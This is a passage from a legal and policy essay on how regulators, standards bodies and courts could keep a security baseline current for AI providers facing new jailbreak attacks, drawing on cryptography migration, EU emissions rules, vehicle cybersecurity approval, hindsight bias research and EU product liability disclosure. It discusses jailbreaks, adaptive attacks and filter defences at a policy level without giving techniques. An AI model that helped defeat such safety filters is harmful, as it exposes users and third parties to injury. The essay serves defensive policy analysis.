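### Raising the baseline on knowledge that is not public

All these regimes assume that the attack is known, but in December 2026 the American government asked companies to act on one that had not been made public. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. According to the notice, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in current use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while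 testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. They brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had acted differently in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, and publishing them could help attackers more than defenders.

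A company can follow the call to migrate without knowing the attack, because the replacement is public. NIST issued its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and the joint statement describes them as unaffected. They could therefore count as the legal state of the art for new systems even while the attack remains secret. Many organisations had already planned to adopt them because of quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the NSA's rules for national security systems already had a deadline of 1 January.

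It is harder to say how fast an ordinary company must replace its existing systems. Under the GDPR it would have to weigh the cost against the risk, and it can't judge the risk of an attack on an unnamed algorithm. Official statements do not help much. The NSA wrote of a "significant threat", but a statement it issued with two other federal bodies on the same day found no "immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Most encryption on the web uses one or the other. The Financial Times, however,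 reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA.

It would be reasonable to require a company to find out where it uses the older algorithms, buy no new systems that depend on them and set a date for replacing the systems it already has. It would be unfair to fine the company in the spring of 2027 for still using a particular algorithm unless an authority had named that algorithm. The two laboratories' timetable shows what is feasible for rich companies that know exactly what they are protecting against, but it is weak evidence of what a clinic could do.

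In product liability, the secrecy of the attack method might not protect a manufacturer. The existence of a weakness has been public since 2 December, and in the blood cases an imprecise warning was enough. The method itself would not count against companies that had never seen it, because Mr Justice Burton considered unpublished research inaccessible. The result again depends on whether a court describes the defect as one broken algorithm or as reliance on ageing cryptography in general.

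Outsiders also need a way to check a secret claim, especially when the people making it sell AI models. The UK's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery, which helps, but the public has to trust that agency too. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack is very easy to verify, since anyone can check that it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. A laboratory could demonstrate such an attack without revealing its method by forging a signature under a test key that outsiders generated. An attack that only saves an attacker some effort is harder to check, and experts may need to examine a formal proof. The joint statement contains neither kind of demonstration.

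A secret jailbreak would be a different problem because there is no public replacement to recommend. An authority that issued a general warning could only advise providers to be more careful. But few companies develop advanced models, while almost every organisation uses cryptography, so an authority could give each affected provider the details in confidence and set a deadline that runs from the day of delivery. A provider that had not received the details should not be liable for lacking a specific defence.

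### How far the comparison applies to jailbreaks

Cryptography and software flaws are easier for the law to deal with because a good remedy usually exists. SHA-256, the usual successor to SHA-1, had withstood years of analysis by the time browsers required it, and a patch normally fixes the flaw it was written for. Jailbreak defences are less dependable, so a fixed date for adopting a particular filter might force every provider to install one that attackers could already bypass.

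Providers also get less warning of jailbreaks, which work on the day they are published. With SHA-1, 12 years passed between the first theoretical attack and a real collision, and the industry used most of that time to replace it. If the baseline for jailbreaks lagged as far behind as it did for MD5, attackers would have years to use a method that any customer could copy.

But those long delays happened mainly because one party had to wait for others to upgrade. A website could not drop TLS 1.0 until its visitors had newer software, and a browser could not reject SHA-1 until websites had new certificates. Provider B could have added a filter, or cut its model off from customer records, without waiting for anyone else, so it cannot cite the slow retirement of MD5 as a measure of reasonable speed. The comparison with old cryptography is closer for a model whose weights are public, because people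 who have copies can keep using them for as long as they like.

A regulator would find the card industry's 2015 conditions more useful than its deadline. Under those conditions, provider B could have kept running its existing chatbot without the filter for a while after day 14, if it had a written plan with interim restrictions and an end date. Any new product launched in that period would have needed a working defence from the start.

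## Who can keep a baseline current: committees, standards bodies, regulators and courts

The card industry could set interim conditions and an end date because one council decided for everyone, but no such body exists for jailbreaks. Expert committees, regulators, standards bodies and courts could all decide when a new attack class counts toward the baseline, and each already makes similar decisions in another field.

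### Expert committees and the best available techniques

Factories and power stations in the EU need permits based on the "best available techniques" for limiting pollution. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive (Directive 2010/75/EU), a technique is available if it exists on a scale that lets the industry use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering its costs and advantages, and if operators have reasonable access to it. The definition doesn't require widespread use, so an industry can't keep the standard low by refusing to buy better equipment. However, an annex lists methods "tried with success on an industrial scale" among the criteria for determining the best available techniques.

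Provider A's filter could meet much of this definition soon after day 14, because it already runs in a commercial service at a tolerable cost. But if the design were secret, competitors would again be unable to use it.

A Commission bureau in Seville, EU-BRITE, organises the exchange of data used to decide which techniques qualify. Member states, industry, environmental groups and the EU's chemicals agency take part. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, describes the first steps for the steel industry (EEB 2026). The bureau surveys the participants and writes a background paper, a kick-off meeting settles what the review will cover, and questionnaires collect data. After a technical working group completes its work, a wider forum gives an opinion, and then representatives of the member states vote.

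The resulting "BAT conclusions" set the emission ranges that plants can achieve with the best available techniques. Authorities base their permits on these ranges but may not prescribe a particular technology. According to EU-BRITE's *FAQs*, anyone can propose a technique on a standard template, but the bureau describes techniques without brand names and does not verify them itself. Once the conclusions are published, authorities have four years to update the permits and make sure the plants comply.

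The steel industry shows how long it takes to update a baseline. The current conclusions, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2012), date from February 2012. EU-BRITE's *BREF News* (2026) announced the start of the next review on 6 March 2026, 14 years later, although the directive now aims for an eight-year cycle. The EEB lists the new review as running from 2026 to 2030. If it ends on time, steel plants may have until 2034 to meet the new conclusions.

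A text takes time to become law even after the experts have finished it. For large power plants, the forum gave its opinion on 20 October 2016, and the European Commission (2017) published the conclusions ten months later. In January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decision because the member states had voted under the wrong majority rule. The court kept the conclusions in force as the plants' baseline while the Commission adopted them again.

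The EU tried to speed up and tighten the system in 2024. The exchange of information for each document may now last no more than four years, and the forum must give its opinion within six months of the working group's last meeting. Authorities must now set the strictest limits a plant can achieve with the best available techniques, whereas previously any limit within the range was enough. The conclusions now also cover emerging techniques. A technique could already count as available even if nobody used it in the member state concerned, and now it can count even if nobody uses it anywhere in the EU.

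Even the faster procedure is far too slow for jailbreaks. If a review had begun on day 0 and taken the full four years, and providers then had four years to comply, the filter would have become compulsory around day 2,900, but the adaptive attack appeared on day 75. The emission ranges also apply to "normal operating conditions", whereas a jailbreak defence matters when someone deliberately creates abnormal conditions.

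Some of the directive's rules would still suit AI. A limit on how often attacks may succeed would last longer than a requirement to install a particular filter, as long as testers kept updating the attacks. The directive also requires authorities to reconsider a permit whenever operational safety requires other techniques, without waiting for the next review. The 2024 amendments let the Commission share confidential business information with officials who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, but most other participants receive it only in anonymous form. An AI committee would need similar rules to discuss how a defence works without publishing instructions for defeating it.

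### Eight-year reviews under the American Clean Air Act

In the United States, section 112 of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic emissions from each type of industrial plant and to review those limits regularly. For large sources, the limit for existing plants must normally be at least as strict as the average performance of the best 12%, or of the best five plants in a small industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that the EPA must review each limit at least every eight years for developments in "practices, processes, or control technologies".

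The agency has often missed this deadline. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022) found that reviews were overdue for 93 of 169 types of source in November 2021. Of these, 42 were at least five years late, and the agency had not started 65. A review that includes a health assessment takes 34 to 74 months, which fits within eight years. The larger problem is the number of reviews, because the agency would have to finish about 21 a year to keep up and had roughly 50 full-time staff for this work.

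The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* reaches a similar conclusion from a different political perspective. The institute, a free-market think tank, examined more than 1,000 deadlines under the Act and found that the EPA had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years. For rules covering a whole industry, the average delay was 7.8 years.

Lawsuits have been the main remedy. Between 2015 and November 2021, the agency completed the combined health and technology review for 55 types of source, 54 of them under a court order or court-approved settlement. The agency can still miss a court-ordered deadline. In a case about plants that burn hazardous waste, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) ordered the agency to finish its rule by 31 December 2025. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports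 that the agency finished it on 3 June 2026 and expected that all the affected plants already met the proposed limits.

The American steel standards are easy to compare with the European ones. *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Rao, 2026), a federal appeals court judgment, sets out the history of the American standards.

| Steel industry | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
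| Earlier standard | March 2012 | 2003 |
| Next review | Began in March 2026 | Finished in 2020, without changes |
| New requirements | Expected around 2030 | April 2024 |
| Deadline for existing plants | Around 2034 | April 2027 for most requirements |
| Time from old standard to new deadline | About 22 years | About 24 years |

The 2024 American rule covers only eight steel mills, owned by two companies. Having few companies to regulate therefore doesn't make a review fast, so AI may not be easier just because few companies develop advanced models.

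The agency also had to correct the rule. It had used data from planned openings with at least two hours' notice to set a smoke limit for certain valves, but the limit also applied to openings with little or no notice. Its data from the best mills were also incomplete. It postponed the 2025 and 2026 deadlines to April 2027, and Rao upheld the postponement in July 2026 because predicting how long compliance takes is a matter for the agency's expertise. A regulator could make the same mistake of relying on unrepresentative data if it set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks using only attacks that the best providers had already learned to stop.

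A regulator's baseline can also become less strict after an election. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress repealed one of the agency's 2024 rules on toxic emissions in 2025, and that in 2026 the agency repealed another, which had tightened limits for some coal-fired power stations. Neither Congress nor the agency had to find that the technology had become worse.

### Approving the manufacturer's process: UN Regulation 155

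A regulator can avoid much of this delay by approving how a company tracks threats and letting the company choose its defences. UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, takes this approach to vehicle cybersecurity. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

A carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to find, assess and deal with threats. The certificate lasts at most three years. The carmaker then needs approval for each type of vehicle. Before granting it, the authority examines the risk assessment and has a vehicle tested to confirm that it has the documented protections.

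After the sale, a manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles for attacks, check whether its protections still work against new threats, and respond within a "reasonable timeframe" where necessary. It must report to the authority at least once a year. If its reports or response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate the manufacturer needs to get new types of vehicle approved.

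Under such a system, a new attack class would count toward the baseline as soon as a competent provider should have noticed it, without a committee first adding it to a list. The EU's code for advanced AI models asks for similar procedures, but a provider can sell a model without getting them approved. Requiring prior approval would give the authority much more influence over a company that had no working procedure.

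Provider B could still have obtained a certificate with well-written procedures and then ignored them. If it had to report only once a year, the authority might not have learned of the provider's inaction until months after the injury. An AI version should therefore require a report whenever a serious attack works on the provider's own model, and the authority should occasionally send the provider a newly published attack and time the response.

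The approach also depends on how strict the authority is. Countries that apply the regulation generally recognise each other's approvals, so a carmaker can apply where it expects the easiest treatment. For AI models in Europe, a single authority such as the AI Office would remove that choice, but it would have to handle all the approvals itself.

### Privately written standards with legal effect

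Standards bodies have better access to technical knowledge than most authorities do, because companies send their own engineers to the committees. This also gives companies considerable influence over rules they will have to follow. European standards bodies are private organisations, yet compliance with a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice address the consequences of giving private bodies' standards this legal effect.

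The first, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14, 2016), began with a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked. The builder blamed pyrite, a mineral that can swell, in the crushed rock it had bought for the foundations. The contract referred to a European standard for such rock, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private body. The Court of Justice held that it could. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes its reference, because the legislation sets the essential requirements and the Commission initiates and supervises the drafting.

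The Court also held that the standard's presumption of fitness for use under the EU's construction rules did not bind a national court deciding whether the seller had supplied goods of proper quality. An AI provider that follows a future cybersecurity standard could similarly be presumed to comply with parts of the AI Act and still lose a contract claim brought by a hospital. If the standard required new tests after a "relevant" attack, judges could also make the final decision on what "relevant" means.

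In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused because the standards were protected by copyright and on sale. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such texts.

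The ruling helps small providers that can't afford to buy many standards, and injured people who want to know what a provider should have done. But a public standard that described a jailbreak filter in detail would also help attackers defeat it. A committee can reduce this problem by publishing the test method and the required result, and leaving the filter's design to each provider's confidential documents.

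Neither ruling would make the AI Act's overdue cybersecurity standard arrive sooner. But the Commission can end a bad standard's legal effect faster than a committee can write a better one. If a member state or the European Parliament formally objects, the Commission can withdraw the standard's reference from the Official Journal, which ends the presumption of conformity. Withdrawal after a serious new attack would stop providers from relying on an outdated standard, but it wouldn't provide a replacement.

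### Courts and the problem of hindsight

Courts depend less on the industry than standards committees do, and Judge Hand's decision about the tugs without radios shows that they can reject a whole trade's habits. But they work very slowly. The driver in the German airbag case waited six years for a judgment that only sent the dispute back to a lower court.

A late court decision, unlike a late committee standard, can still judge past conduct by the baseline that was current at the time. A court that decides in 2032 can hold provider B to what was known and feasible on day 120, whereas a new emission limit does nothing about pollution released before its deadline. But providers have to guess the baseline in advance, and a judge who already knows about the injury has to reconstruct it.

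Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people do this. They split 76 Stanford students into three groups, and each group heard about 30 minutes of recorded testimony with slides. The testimony concerned a city's drawbridge, which might cause a flood if ice or debris caught under it. An operator to watch the bridge in winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. The instructions applied Judge Hand's formula, so the operator was worth the money only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

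The first group played members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The other two groups played jurors deciding, after a flood had damaged a bakery, whether the city should have hired one. The testimony was nearly identical across the groups. In one of the jury groups, the judge also warned participants about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently.

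| Group | Thought the precaution was required |
|---|---|
| Before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Knowing about the flood more than doubled the share of participants who thought the operator was necessary, and the warning made almost no difference. Those who knew about the flood also judged it more probable.

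The participants were students who decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. They received no instruction on the burden of proof, and such an instruction might have helped the city in a real trial. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that the first group may have been the one that was wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet caused harm. If so, a company's engineers could make the same mistake when they decide that a new jailbreak can wait.

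Later experiments have found the same effect in other negligence cases, and it tends to grow with the severity of the harm. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes earlier evidence on professional judges as sparse and inconsistent, but its own experiment found the bias in their decisions on a criminal case. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more optimistic that instructing jurors can reduce the bias.

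The example case shows where hindsight could change the result. The earlier cost calculation assumed that one successful attack in 1,000 causes an injury. Against attackers who try the original attack once, the filter is worth its cost if the true figure is above one in 5,000, so a judge who overestimates the risk will still reach the right answer. Against attackers who use the adaptive attack ten times each, the filter is worth its cost only if the figure is above about one in 190. A judge influenced by a terrible injury might guess one in 100 and find against a provider that had sensibly decided not to use the filter.

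Withholding the outcome from the person who assesses the risk would be a better safeguard than a warning. Jurors can hardly forget that an accident has happened, but a court could appoint an expert who hasn't been told. The court could give the expert the research available on day 119 and anonymised files from several providers, and ask which providers had taken adequate precautions. The expert's answer would still depend on the quality of the files.

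### How a claimant can get the provider's evidence

Those files usually belong to the provider. It knows which attacks its testers tried, when an employee first read the paper and what the attacker typed, while the injured person may know only that the model caused harm. Articles 9 and 10 of the new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), reduce the injured person's disadvantage.

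Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as necessary and proportionate. The preamble extends this duty to documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying its data, so provider B might have to produce a readable list of the attacker's attempts. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing.

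The day 0 paper would be a good start for a claim against provider B, particularly if it tested B's model. The claimant could then ask for test results, earlier warnings and internal discussions about the filter. The directive does not harmonise disclosure by third parties, so the claimant's access to provider A's data on how well the filter worked depends on national law.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but tells courts to presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations:

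| Situation | What the court presumes | Use against provider B |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The defect | Strong, if it withholds logs or test results |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect | Possible once a suitable rule applies, such as the AI Act's high-risk duties |
| An obvious malfunction occurs during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The defect | Weak, because a deliberate attack is hardly ordinary use |
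| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | Limited until there are similar cases to compare |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Probably the most useful |

The last rule seems well suited to claims about AI. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and says that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The claimant then only has to show that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the harm. The provider can rebut any of the presumptions, for instance with records showing that the attacker used a different method.

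A provider that never tested its model may have little to disclose, and Article 9 covers only evidence at its disposal. Provider B would not trigger the first presumption merely by running no tests. This could reward providers for not testing, although the claimant could still rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. The preamble partly addresses this problem by presuming a product defective if it lacks logging functions that the law requires. A general duty to test against new attacks and keep the results would address more of it.

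These rules help one claimant at a time, and a court may keep the most informative documents confidential. Member states must publish final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts in such cases, and the Commission must keep them in a public database. Other providers will therefore be able to learn what courts require, but only after the first appeals are decided.

### Speed, expertise, independence and legal certainty

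Each institution is weak on at least one of the four qualities that matter most here:

| Institution | Speed | Expertise | Independence from industry | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert committee | Slow: eight years or more from review to compliance | High, with data from many plants | Medium: industry sits beside states and environmental groups | High once the text is final |
| Regulator that reviews standards itself | Slow unless someone sues | High, but short of staff | High in law, but exposed to changes of government | High until the next revision or repeal |
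| Regulator that approves a company's process | Fast if the company does its job | The company's own, checked by the authority | Medium: the authority relies on the company's reports | Clear about the process, vague about the result |
| Standards body | Slow, though the Commission can withdraw a standard's legal effect sooner | High | Low to medium | High for those who follow the standard, but not complete |
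| Court | Slow, but can apply the knowledge of the time of the harm | Low without outside experts | High | Low before the first judgments |

Approving a company's process is the only one of these methods that could lead to a response within days of a new attack, because the provider itself has to act. It is also the easiest to satisfy with paperwork alone. The strongest safeguard against that would be a court that could order the provider to disclose its records after an injury, since a company that expects outsiders to read its test results has a reason to run the tests properly.

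Committees and standards bodies write texts that last for years, so they should set test methods and leave the choice of filters to providers. A public authority could then announce which attacks testers must add. The proposed AI Office register could do the same for defences. However, the American record suggests that it would fall behind unless the law set a deadline for each decision and let outsiders sue when the office missed one.
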